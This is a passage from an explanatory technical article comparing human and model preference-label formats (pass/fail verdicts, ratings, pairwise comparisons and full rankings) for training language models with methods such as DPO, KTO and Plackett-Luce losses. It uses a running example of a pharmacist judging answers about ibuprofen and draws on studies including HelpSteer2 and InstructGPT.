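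In the second test, the labels came from an existing reward model, and training on the size of the differences raised the average reward 50% more than DPO did. But those labels were exact, and human labelers can't give exact values.

The third test trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the real sums. The table shows how often each method ranked the response labelers preferred higher in held-out pairs.

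| Pairs counted | DPO | Trained on sums |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by the sums | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Preferred response better in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Preferred response better in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

Training on the sums made the model respond less to style and more to substance, as intended. However, both methods did little better than chance over all pairs, and the results depended heavily on β. The first row becomes 50% against 65% with β at 0.01, and 34% for both methods with β at 0.25. This variation makes it hard to say how much the sums would help another team.

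The labels have weaknesses too. The sums are only what people said they would pay. Whitfill and Slocum cite research finding that real and hypothetical payments usually give similar results, but it did not cover chatbot answers. In a small check, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

The argument supports neither single assessments nor comparisons as strongly as its title suggests. The proposed remedy is still a paired judgment, which adds the size of the difference but doesn't show whether either response meets a standard. The pharmacist might put a high price on replacing D with C because D is so dangerous, even if C also fails the standard.

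Ordinary ratings don't solve the problem either. Whitfill and Slocum point out that a response rated 5 is not five times as good as one rated 1. Ratings also tend to measure how well a response answers its own prompt. A perfect limerick and a perfect answer about ibuprofen would both get a 5, although the second matters more. Two developers could agree on every rating, or on every pass and fail, and still prefer different models, so the proof appears to extend to ratings and pass/fail judgments.

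A developer can supply some of the missing information without asking the experts, by giving medical prompts more weight in training than requests for limericks. This weighting would not distinguish a serious medical error from a trivial one. The pharmacist could make that distinction by recording how much harm each failed response might cause.

He and colleagues got their best results from pairs whose scores differed by 2 or 3 points. Pairs that differed by 4 or more gave results 5.42 points worse on average, so larger differences in quality are not necessarily more useful to learn from. This doesn't contradict Whitfill and Slocum, because a gap in scores shows how easily one can tell two responses apart, whereas a price is meant to show how much the difference matters. The benchmarks He and colleagues used also give no extra weight to a question about drug safety.

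A related problem arises when the judges want different things. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that anonymous comparisons from two or more types of user are not enough to determine which responses have the highest average value to those users. A team can avoid part of this problem with little effort by recording who made each judgment.

### What a single assessment leaves out

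The pharmacist passed both A and B and failed both C and D, so her judgments don't record that A is better than B or that D is more dangerous than C. Ratings on a scale can record some of these differences, but not any smaller than one step.

A pass also depends on how strict the expert is. A second pharmacist might accept only responses that ask which blood-pressure drug the person takes. She would fail B, which the first pharmacist passed, even though both would choose A over B and B over C. If they divide the work, their file will contain both passes and failures for equally good answers.

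Detailed instructions reduce such differences but don't remove them. For *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers, ten of them hired experts, rated model responses from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a scoring rubric and an example of an answer worth 5. Two people rated each response. Their ratings matched only 52.2% of the time and differed by more than two points 17.1% of the time. They mostly agreed on which responses were poor but often disagreed about which were very good. If pharmacists behave in the same way, they will apply a pass mark that means "not dangerous" more consistently than one that means "excellent".

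A single score reflects the prompt as well as the response. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. But 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, since some prompts get poor answers from every model. Within a prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Choosing the highest-scoring response gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have given. A team that checks its experts' ratings only by overall correlation could likewise overestimate how well those ratings distinguish between responses to the same prompt.

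Neither format records why a response is bad. An expert may fail C because the warning is missing, or prefer C to D because D gives false reassurance, but only the fail or the preference is recorded. *PersEvalBench* (2026) notes this problem in tests of whether an assistant appropriately uses what it knows about a user. Single scores and comparisons could both identify the worse response, but neither showed whether it used the information too little or too much.

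### When models do the judging

Most experiments that test the two formats on the same responses use language models as judges, because their judgments are cheap. In these experiments, models consistently give many responses the same score but call few ties when they compare them. GPT-5 gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs, but called a tie in 3.9% when it compared them. Where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one response, Landesberg found that comparisons favoured that response 78.5% of the time.

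The five judges in PersEvalBench assessed 403 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response singly and by comparing the two. Their single scores put the better response ahead 63.0% of the time and tied 35.9% of the time, so about 1% of pairs were in the wrong order. Their comparisons were right 89.0% of the time and wrong about one time in nine. A team that can discard ties might therefore prefer single scores, whereas one that has to choose a response every time would do better with comparisons.

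When a model picks the better of two responses, its choice sometimes means very little. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models gave two sets of responses almost the same average score, with gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points on a ten-point scale. The same models still picked winners when they had to choose, but on many questions with nearly equal scores, they picked a different winner when they judged again.

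Irrelevant features can also decide a comparison. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two responses a model judge preferred, then had a model rewrite the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering. They told the rewriting model to keep the factual content unchanged, including any errors. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of cases when it compared the two responses, but in only 9% when it scored each one separately.

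Those prompts were open-ended, so a change of tone might sometimes have been a real improvement. A second experiment avoided this problem by having judges assess only whether responses followed formatting rules that a program could check. When both responses followed all the rules, judges correctly gave them equal single scores 85 to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2 to 7% of paired comparisons. Judges giving single scores could still tell a response that broke the rules from one that followed them, so the ties were not just a result of insensitive scoring. Making the rule-breaking response more assertive barely changed the accuracy of single scores but sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons. The judges were four open Llama and Qwen models, so stronger models may behave differently.

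Single scores have their own biases. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) reports that the language of a response shifts its score considerably. But within each language, the judges scored the better response at least as high as the worse one about as often as in English. The shift affected both responses in a pair, so it had little effect on their order. The two results may be compatible because comparing responses removes a bias that affects both equally, such as language, while a feature that only one of them has, such as a confident tone, can still change which one judges choose.

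Only comparisons can be biased by the order in which responses are shown. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a system's response won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, and for some systems the difference reached 25 points. The study still favours comparisons, provided that each pair is shown in both orders, because no number of test questions made scores from a generic rubric reliable enough. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026), comparisons of academic papers matched human scores better than single ratings did, but only because of where the scores fell on the scale, and the advantage disappeared after recalibration.

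Two studies of building training data from model judgments make opposite recommendations. In the first, He and colleagues recommend scoring each response separately. DPO on pairs built from single scores averaged 43.45 on benchmarks, against 41.47 when the judge saw two responses at once. They suspect that two responses are too much for the judge to take in. In the second, *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) recommend showing two responses together, because single scoring often gave similar responses identical scores in their preliminary experiments.

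The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because in both, the judge that saw two responses scored each one instead of just choosing between them. The studies therefore test whether a judge should see a second response while scoring the first, and provide little evidence on whether choosing works better than rating. The two groups also had different needs, since He and colleagues could leave out pairs with equal scores and still have enough for training, while Jin and colleagues wanted a preference for every pair among five responses to each prompt. He and colleagues have the stronger evidence because they trained models on both kinds of label.

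This evidence is not conclusive for human experts. A pharmacist who knows the drug combination is risky should be harder to sway with a confident tone than a small language model, although Tripathi and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar biases in people. The pharmacist also gets tired and may judge a response more kindly after reading several bad ones, whereas a model can start afresh each time.

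## Converting between formats and collecting both

A team that has one kind of judgment can often convert it into another without going back to its experts. The conversion takes a few lines of code, but it can't add information the experts didn't give, and it sometimes produces labels they would reject. The table shows the results of converting the pharmacist's judgments of the four ibuprofen responses.

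| Original judgments | Converted into | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passes and failures | Pairs | A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D |
| Ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 | Pairs | All six pairs, because no two ratings are equal |
| Ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 | Passes and failures | Her own verdicts, if the team sets the pass mark at 3 |
| All six comparisons | Good and bad labels | A always good, D always bad, B and C sometimes one and sometimes the other |
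| All six comparisons | Ratings | Only an order, unless some responses also have ratings |

### Passes and failures into pairs

A passed response is better than a failed one, so two passes and two failures on the same prompt give four preference pairs. DPO can train on these pairs just as it would on direct comparisons, so the expert needs to judge several responses to each prompt but doesn't have to compare them. In a direct comparison, the expert may prefer one failed response to another. Converted pairs avoid this problem because the preferred response has always met the standard.

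The four pairs don't include A against B or C against D, but two extra comparisons would supply these. Four single assessments and two comparisons would give the team both the full order and the pass mark, whereas six comparisons give only the order.

If j of a prompt's k responses pass, they yield j × (k − j) pairs. A prompt yields none if its responses all pass or all fail, although KTO can still use the verdicts. If each response passes with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a prompt yields at least one pair is

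1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k

| Pass rate | 2 responses per prompt | 4 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 99% |
| 70% | 42% | 75% | 94% |
| 90% | 18% | 34% | 57% |

Pass rates of 30% and 10% give the same results as 70% and 90%, respectively. A model that nearly always passes or nearly always fails therefore produces few pairs, however carefully the experts work.

For a fixed number of assessments, judging more responses per prompt gives more pairs of one passing and one failing response. At a pass rate of 70%, 100 assessments yield 21 pairs on average if the experts judge two responses to each of 50 prompts, and 63 if they judge four responses to each of 25 prompts. But the 63 pairs cover only about 19 prompts and reuse the same responses, so they are probably less useful for training than 63 pairs from different prompts.

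The formula overestimates how many prompts yield a pair when some prompts are much harder than others. Suppose half the prompts have a pass rate of 95% and half have 45%. The average is still 70%, and with four responses per prompt the formula gives 75%, but only 53% of prompts yield a pair.

The same pharmacist should also judge all the responses to a prompt. If a strict pharmacist fails one response and a lenient pharmacist passes another, the resulting pair may reflect only the difference in strictness.

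### Pairs into good and bad labels

The usual way to turn pairs into unpaired labels is to mark each winner good and each loser bad. Much of the evidence for KTO comes from labels made this way. This method marks C as good because it beat D, although C lacks the warning and failed the standard, and marks B as bad because it lost to A, although B passed.

The pharmacist's six comparisons produce twelve labels, and ten match her verdicts. B is labeled good twice and bad once, while C is labeled good once and bad twice, so a majority vote over each response's labels would recover all four verdicts. This works only because half the responses passed. If all four were dangerous, the comparisons would produce the same twelve labels, and a majority vote would still mark two responses as good.

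Most datasets have only one pair per prompt, which leaves nothing to vote on. If both responses pass or both fail, one of the two labels must be wrong. Assuming that experts never prefer a failing response to a passing one, the share of wrong labels is

( p² + (1 − p)² ) / 2

This comes to 29% at a pass rate of 70% and 41% at 90%. It is never below 25%.

One extra verdict on the winner would prevent the most harmful of these errors. If the pharmacist prefers C to D and then fails C, D has failed too, and both are correctly labeled bad. If C passes, it is correctly labeled good, but D needs its own verdict.

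### Comparisons into ratings

A few ratings can supply the absolute level of quality, which comparisons don't measure. Zhao and colleagues found that art experts agreed more when comparing paintings than when rating them. They used both kinds of judgment to score each painting from 1 to 5. They took the order from the comparisons and used paintings with agreed ratings as *anchors* to tie that order to an absolute scale.

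The anchors were the paintings whose ratings the experts disagreed on least, with up to two at each of levels 2, 3 and 4. Each combination of painting category and criterion had three to six anchors among its 50 paintings.

They then scored the paintings with the Elo method from chess. Every painting starts with 1,500 points, and each comparison moves points from the loser to the winner, more of them if the result was unexpected. After each pass through the comparisons, the anchors move 15% of the way back towards fixed targets, which are 400 points apart for neighbouring ratings. The other paintings follow because the comparisons link them to the anchors. After 150 passes, a formula converts each painting's points q into a rating:

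score = 1 + 4 · sigmoid( a·q + b )

The sigmoid keeps every score between 1 and 5. The constants a and b come from fitting the formula to the anchors' ratings. Zhao and colleagues left out levels 1 and 5 to avoid problems at the ends of the scale, since the formula reaches those values only when q is infinite.

In the ibuprofen example, the comparison scores for A, B, C and D were 2, 1, 0 and −1. Suppose the pharmacist also rates B as 4 and C as 2. Then a is 2.2 and b is −1.1, and the formula gives A a rating of 4.9 and D a rating of 1.1. Adding 10 to every score would change b to −23.1 but leave all four ratings the same, because the two anchors remove the arbitrary constant.

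To test the anchors, Zhao and colleagues repeated the scoring with an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The scores from the two methods differed by 0.157 points on average with anchors and by 0.282 without them. Their distributions were similar in all 15 combinations of category and criterion with anchors, but in only eight without them. The anchors therefore fix the scale, but they hardly affect the order, since the rank correlation between the methods was 0.995 with them and 0.999 without.

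This agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because both methods used the same anchors and any error in the anchors' ratings would affect both. Zhao and colleagues also tried several spacings between the anchor levels and chose among them by how well the two methods agreed, so some of the agreement results from that choice.

Once a scale exists, placing a new item on it takes few comparisons. In a part of the project that used an AI model as the judge, the team compared each new painting with ten of 50 paintings already on the scale. Scoring 3,000 paintings took about 31,000 calls to the model, while comparing every pair would have taken 4.5 million.

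The method would save much less work with language-model responses. A few anchors were enough for 50 paintings because the experts' comparisons linked all the paintings. Experts normally compare only responses to the same prompt, so every prompt would need its own anchors. If a prompt had four responses, rating two as anchors would save little work over rating all four.

It might take less work for the pharmacist to write one reference answer per prompt that only just meets the standard. She could then compare every response with it and pass any that is at least as good. This method is untested, and she might prefer a well-written response that lacks the warning to a clumsy reference answer that includes it, so she would have to compare them on the standard alone.

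### Ratings and comparisons from the same annotators

Conversion wouldn't matter much if ratings already contained all the information in comparisons. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia tested this by collecting both ratings and comparisons for the same responses. For each pair, three to five annotators first rated both responses on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then chose one of seven options: one response or the other was slightly better, better or much better, or neither was valid.

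The form had no option for a tie, because the team wanted annotators to look harder for differences. Annotators could select "Neither response is valid" when both responses were so bad that choosing a winner was pointless. In one example, the question was what time it is in Singapore when it is 1 pm in San Francisco. The responses gave 8 pm and 10 pm, but the answer is 4 or 5 am the next day, depending on the season. This option would keep C from being wrongly labelled good, since the pharmacist could reject both C and D. Wang and colleagues excluded these judgments from training, but a team that trains on unpaired labels could keep them by labelling both responses bad.

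The annotators' raw choices had a weighted kappa of only 0.489. For each pair, the team averaged the three most similar choices, then dropped the 10% of pairs on which these three were still far apart. For example, if the choices were −3, −1, 2 and 3, the team would keep −1, 2 and 3, but drop the pair because these span four points. Kappa rose to 0.843 after these steps, and to 0.878 after the team also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero. As with the students' judgments of chatbot answers, agreement rose because disagreements were removed.

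The filtering did help training, however. The best reward model of this kind scored 93.7 on RewardBench, which measures how often a model scores the better of two responses higher. The score was 92.7 when the team put the disputed pairs back, and 92.3 when they also used all the annotators' choices.

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.90 with the direction and strength of the preference between them. This is a much closer match than in the earlier crowdworker study, but here the same people gave both the ratings and the preferences, with both responses in front of them.

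When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues conclude that comparisons can separate responses that a five-point scale cannot. That is plausible, but the task's rules may account for part of the figure. Annotators couldn't declare a tie and were told to prefer the shorter response if two seemed otherwise equal. Keeping the three most similar choices also creates apparent agreement. If five people picked "slightly better" for one side or the other at random, at least three would always match, and the team would record a consistent preference every time.

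### Training on one format, the other or both

The stronger evidence that comparisons add information comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on the ratings, on the comparisons and on both in turn.

| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, with strength as a required gap | 91.5 |
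| Comparisons, with strength as a weight | 92.7 |
| Ratings, then comparisons weighted by strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings, then pairs converted from those ratings | 92.9 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength, then ratings | 92.2 |

The ratings model learned by regression, and the others used versions of the Bradley-Terry loss. Writing m for the strength of a preference, from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better", the two ways of using it are

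required gap: −log sigmoid( score of winner − score of loser − m )

weight: −m · log sigmoid( score of winner − score of loser )

If a model scores a "much better" response one point above the other response, the required-gap loss is 2.13 and the weighted loss is 0.94. The required-gap loss penalises the model heavily because the gap is too small, even though the order is right. Weighting only makes strong preferences count for more, much as if each "much better" pair appeared three times in the file. A team whose software accepts only plain pairs could therefore keep some of the strength information by repeating those pairs.

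On these results, ratings and comparisons are about equally useful for training a reward model, provided that the comparisons include strength of preference. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave the best score, but it was only 0.7 points higher than training on ratings alone. For each training run, the team reported the highest RewardBench score among several saved versions, which makes small differences unreliable. Removing 42 training prompts that overlapped with the test lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3. The combined model was also trained on both sets of labels, so the experiment doesn't show that collecting both is better than spending the same money on more of one.

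The two-step model's scores also lose their original meaning. The ratings model typically scores responses between 0 and 4, the range of the ratings it learned from, where 4 means perfectly helpful. After training on comparisons and a final adjustment that raised its RewardBench score to 94.1, the best model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. Wang and colleagues consider ratings models best for filtering training data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley-Terry models best for reinforcement learning. A team that wants to do both should keep a copy of the model from before the second step.

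Unsurprisingly, pairs converted from the ratings added nothing to a model that had already learned those ratings. A fairer test used DPO to train the same Llama model separately on direct comparisons and on pairs converted from the helpfulness ratings. On AlpacaEval, direct comparisons raised the model's score from 38.1 to 40.4, while converted pairs lowered it to 32.6. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the model scored 52.8 with direct comparisons and 47.7 with converted pairs, both below its starting score of 55.7. On MT-Bench, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 8.66 and 8.61, both above the starting score of 8.22.

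The number of pairs probably explains little of this gap. About 27% of the pairs could not be converted because their ratings were equal, and the team dropped 22% of the direct comparisons because they averaged out to no preference. Removing disputed pairs may have given the direct comparisons some advantage. Even so, a team that already knows it will use DPO has some reason to ask for comparisons directly instead of deriving them from ratings.

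The annotators also explained each choice in writing, which might have supplied the reasons that neither format records. A model trained to write these explanations before naming the better response scored 88.1 on RewardBench, while one trained to name the better response without an explanation scored 90.0. The explanations may still help people check the data.

### The format Nvidia chose next

Nvidia's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, is more than four times as large. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of 40,476 pairs and published them as comparisons with strength, using the same seven options. They say they chose this format mainly for continuity with the 2024 dataset. They trained their standard reward models with the strength-weighted loss because it had done better than the other Bradley-Terry losses, and they started from a Llama model without first training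 it on ratings. They used the reward models mainly for reinforcement learning, for which the 2024 paper had already recommended models trained on comparisons.

The annotators still rated each response on five scales before comparing, and the guidelines tied the comparison to the difference in helpfulness. "Slightly better" meant a difference of at most one point, "better" one or two points, and "much better" at least two. An annotator who followed these rules was partly converting her own ratings into a preference, so the comparisons aren't an independent second measurement. Nvidia also used both kinds of label to train a second type of reward model, which writes a critique before scoring. That model's reward for each attempt depended on how close the attempt came to the annotators' helpfulness ratings and to their preference.

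Even with these definitions, groups of annotators may use the strength scale differently. Annotators from one company compared responses to general, scientific and programming prompts, and mostly chose "better". Annotators from another company compared responses to non-English prompts, and their preferences clustered around zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that the companies had trained their annotators differently, but the non-English prompts may also have been easier, which would make the responses more alike. If the cause is training, annotators differ in how they use the strength scale just as they do with ratings, and weighting the loss by strength gives more influence to the group that reports stronger preferences.

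Many annotators were specialists. Those judging scientific answers had relevant degrees, and those judging code had worked as software engineers. But the guidelines required annotators to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset should contain no questions like the one about ibuprofen.

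## Ranking three or more responses

Nvidia's annotators judged two responses to each prompt. When there are more than two, an expert can rank them all. If the pharmacist ranks the four ibuprofen responses, her ranking implies six pairwise comparisons. She would record only two if she read the same four responses but just compared A with B and C with D.

### How much a ranking contains

The six comparisons are not independent. Once the pharmacist has put A above B and B above C, A is above C even if she never compared those two. Four responses have 24 possible orders, so a ranking carries at most log2(24), or about 4.6 bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Six separate comparisons could carry up to 6 bits, and two could carry up to 2. Errors are linked too, so if she misreads D and puts it first when it belongs last, all three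 comparisons involving D are wrong.

### The Plackett-Luce model

The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a choice between two responses. The *Plackett-Luce model* extends it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The assessor picks the best of all the responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on to the end. For K responses listed from best to worst,

P(ranking) = product over i = 1 to K of exp(score i) / ( exp(score i) + … + exp(score K) )

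Suppose A, B and C have the scores 2, 1 and 0. The probability that A comes first is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰), or 0.665. If A is first, B comes before C with probability e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰), or 0.731. The order A, B, C therefore has a probability of 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. The probabilities of the other five orders range from 0.216 for B, A, C down to 0.024 for C, B, A.

With two responses there is only one real choice, and the probability of ranking A first is exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)). This equals the sigmoid of A's score minus B's, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. The two models also agree about any pair within a longer ranking. A comes before B in three of the six orders, and the probabilities of those three add up to 0.731, the same probability Bradley-Terry gives when A scores one point higher than B.

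A constant added to every score cancels in each fraction, so the term Z(x), which cancels in a DPO pair, also cancels at every stage of a ranking. Rafailov and colleagues pointed this out in the original DPO paper and derived the ranked form in an appendix. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, write the loss for one ranking as

loss = sum over i = 1 to K of [ log( exp(r_i) + … + exp(r_K) ) − r_i ]

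where r is β times the log ratio, as before. With two responses this is the ordinary DPO loss. As in DPO, the cancellation also removes the absolute level of quality.

### How OpenAI used rankings for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. When the team shuffled all these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, learning details of the training examples that did not help it judge new ones. In a ranking of nine, each response belongs to eight pairs, so the model trains on the same text eight times in one pass.

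The team solved this by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same training step and averaging their losses. The reward model no longer overfitted and became much better at predicting preferences in held-out data. Training was also faster, since the model scored each response only once. Averaging gives a ranking of nine responses the same total weight as a ranking of four, even though it contains six times as many pairs.

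The resulting reward models were about as accurate as the labels allowed. When trained on judgments from four-fifths of the labelers, they predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, while the labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time.

### Whole rankings against split pairs

Splitting a ranking into pairs treats dependent comparisons as independent. If responses A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, multiplying the three pair probabilities gives the order A, B, C a probability of 0.471 instead of 0.486. It also gives a combined probability of 13% to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain.

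Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, worked out what this costs. They assumed that people's rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model and that a response's score is a weighted sum of d fixed features, such as the numbers in a language model's last layer. A reward model then only has to learn the weights. With n rankings and a probability of at least 1 − δ, the error in the weights is at most

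C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

where C is a constant. A bound of this form holds for training on split pairs too, because each pair taken alone still follows Bradley-Terry. But with many rankings, the estimates from whole rankings vary less around the true weights, so whole rankings use the data more efficiently.

The table shows the calculated size of this advantage for responses that are about equally good. It gives the number of independent comparisons needed to determine the scores as precisely as one ranking.

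| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Value if used whole | Value if split into pairs | Comparisons if no response is used twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 7.1 | 6.4 | 3 |
| 9 | 36 | 12.3 | 10.8 | 4 |

A ranking of four responses is worth nearly twice as much as two comparisons of the same responses, before counting the extra time it takes. Splitting it into pairs loses about 6% of its value, and splitting a ranking of nine loses about 12%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from collecting the ranking, and a team whose software accepts only pairs loses little by splitting it. These figures hold only if people's errors follow the Plackett-Luce model. A ranking of nine long answers would be worth less if the expert tired halfway through.

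Zhu and colleagues also show that good estimates do not guarantee a good policy. In one of their examples, a policy that always picks the response with the highest learned score performs much worse than the best policy, however much data there is, because responses that rarely appear in the data can get scores that are far too high. Their remedy is to lower the scores of such responses.

### Ways to train on a ranking

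The simplest way to use the ranking A, B, C, D is to keep only the best and worst responses as one DPO pair. Other methods pair the best response with each of the others, or use all six pairs. Ranked DPO and Preference Ranking Optimization (PRO) use the full list. PRO, a 2024 method, combines the Plackett-Luce formula with a different score for each response.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proposes f-RPO, a loss with separate terms for each response. One set of terms raises every response except the last, with more weight on higher ranks. Another set lowers every response except the first, with more weight on lower ranks. For two responses, one version of f-RPO is exactly half the APO-zero loss.

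A method can also learn from a *partial order*, which leaves some pairs unranked. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) do this in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* by adding up the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all the complete rankings that fit the known comparisons. If the experts record only passes and failures, every pass ranks above every failure, and the responses within each group stay unranked.

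These methods treat the pharmacist's responses quite differently. The table shows how strongly each method pushes each response's log ratio up or down at the start of training, scaled so that the push on A is +1. Every log ratio is zero at that point, so the size of each push depends only on the ranks.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best against each of the others | +1 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
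| All six pairs | +1 | +0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |
| Full list, ranked DPO | +1 | +0.56 | −0.11 | −1.44 |
| Full list, f-RPO | +1 | +0.50 | −0.22 | −1.28 |
| Passes above failures | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

The second method lowers B as much as the dangerous D, even though B passed the standard. The next three methods raise B and lower C, which happens to match the pharmacist's verdicts because half the responses passed. These methods would still lower C and D if all four had passed, and would still raise A and B if all four had failed.

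Some methods need a quality score for each response as well as its rank. *Ordinal Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and Yin, 2024) uses *normalized discounted cumulative gain*, a measure from research on search engines. The measure converts each response's quality q, between 0 and 1, into a gain of 2^q − 1. The gain counts in full if the model ranks the response first, 63% if second, 50% if third and 43% if fourth. The measure then adds up these discounted gains and divides by the highest possible total, so a perfect order scores 1. The paper's method, OPO, trains the policy on a smooth approximation of this measure. LiPO, another 2024 method, trains on pairs but gives more weight to pairs whose responses differ greatly in gain and position.

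With the pharmacist's ratings of 5, 4, 2 and 1 rescaled to run from 0 to 1, swapping A and B lowers the score by 7.7%, while swapping C and D lowers it by only 0.9%. This emphasis on the top ranks suits a search engine, since people mostly look at the first few results, but it works less well for drug advice, because D could do much more harm than C. The score also requires a quality figure for each response, which a ranking doesn't supply, so the team would have to collect ratings too or invent a number for each rank.

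### What the experiments found

Zhao, Wang and Yin compared these methods on lists of eight responses per prompt. They trained two models and measured how often each beat its starting version. The table shows the win rates averaged over four tests.

| Method | Qwen2, 0.5 billion parameters | Mistral, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| Best against each of the others | 58.1% | 79.2% |
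| All pairs | 58.7% | 78.3% |
| LiPO's weighted pairs | 58.8% | 80.7% |
| Full list, ranked DPO | 58.2% | 79.4% |
| OPO | 60.2% | 80.8% |

For Mistral, the largest gain by far came from using more than one pair per prompt. Zhao, Wang and Yin think the worst response is often so poor that the model learns little from comparing it with the best. Ranked DPO did slightly better than all pairs with Mistral and slightly worse with Qwen2. OPO had the highest average for both models, but its lead over LiPO on Mistral was negligible. One of the four tests used the same reward model that had labeled the training data, so the results are less independent than they appear.

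Haldar and colleagues compared ranked DPO with ordinary DPO more directly, using five responses per prompt. They used Spearman correlation to measure how closely a model's probabilities for fixed responses followed the target order. A correlation of 1 means the orders match, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a small Qwen model, the correlation was 0.031 before training, 0.100 after ordinary DPO and 0.113 after ranked DPO. For two other models, ranked DPO raised it from 0.042 to 0.047 and from 0.448 to 0.453. Both methods used the same number of training steps, but a ranking of five contains ten pairs, so if each step handled the same number of records, ranked DPO learned from far more comparisons.

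f-RPO's two main versions reached 0.149 and 0.165 on the same small Qwen model, so changing the loss made more difference than changing from pairs to rankings. They also did better when an AI judge compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models. On a larger Qwen model, for example, one version won 81% of the time, against 57% for ranked DPO. Since that version is closely related to APO-zero, which needs no ranking, part of its advantage may come from the separate terms for each response.

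In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) found small gains from full rankings in a different task, describing videos. They had a language model add one error after another to a good caption to produce a chain of steadily worse captions. On a ten-point scale for accuracy and relevance, one model scored 7.57 when trained with DPO on the two best captions. Training it on the best caption against all the others also gave 7.57, and training it on the full ranking gave 7.67. Three other combinations of model and dataset showed similar gains of about 0.1 over DPO.

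Ranked DPO did not clearly improve on ordinary DPO for programming answers from the website Stack Exchange. In *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that it scored 25.7% on one preference measure, against 25.0% for ordinary DPO, but 80.7% against 81.3% on the other. PRO scored 30.3% and 66.1%, a gain on the first measure and a large loss on the second. RRHF scored higher than both PRO and ranked DPO on both measures. They count RRHF as a list method and conclude that list methods beat pairwise ones, but RRHF compares responses two at a time.

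The evidence therefore favours judging more than two responses per prompt, but only weakly supports training on the whole ranking instead of on the pairs it contains.

### Who ordered the responses

Hardly any of these rankings came from people, apart from InstructGPT's. Zhao, Wang and Yin used reward models to score the responses, as did Haldar and colleagues. The video captions were ordered by how many errors the language model had added. Yang and colleagues' own method combines readers' votes with a computed similarity between question and answer. Ouyang and colleagues used human rankings for InstructGPT but trained only on the pairs, so their work doesn't show whether training on the whole ranking would have been better.

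A reward model's rankings have two advantages over an expert's. The model gives every response a number, so its preferences can never be circular, and the size of each gap is known. Haldar and colleagues used the gaps to discard rankings in which neighbouring responses had similar scores. An expert ranking several answers from one model would often have to order responses that close in quality. The reported gains may therefore be larger than a team would get from human rankings of similar length.

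### Middle ranks and ties

The middle of a ranking is probably its least reliable part. If the Plackett-Luce model holds and A, B, C and D have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, A comes first 64% of the time and D comes last 70% of the time, but B comes second only 46% of the time and C third only 48%. This happens even though the scores are evenly spaced, because a response in the middle can move either up or down. None of these experiments measured how reliable experts' middle ranks are in practice.

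Wu and colleagues reduce the damage from wrong ranks by adding a second term to the loss:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) · loss for the recorded ranking + ρ · loss for the worst-case ranking

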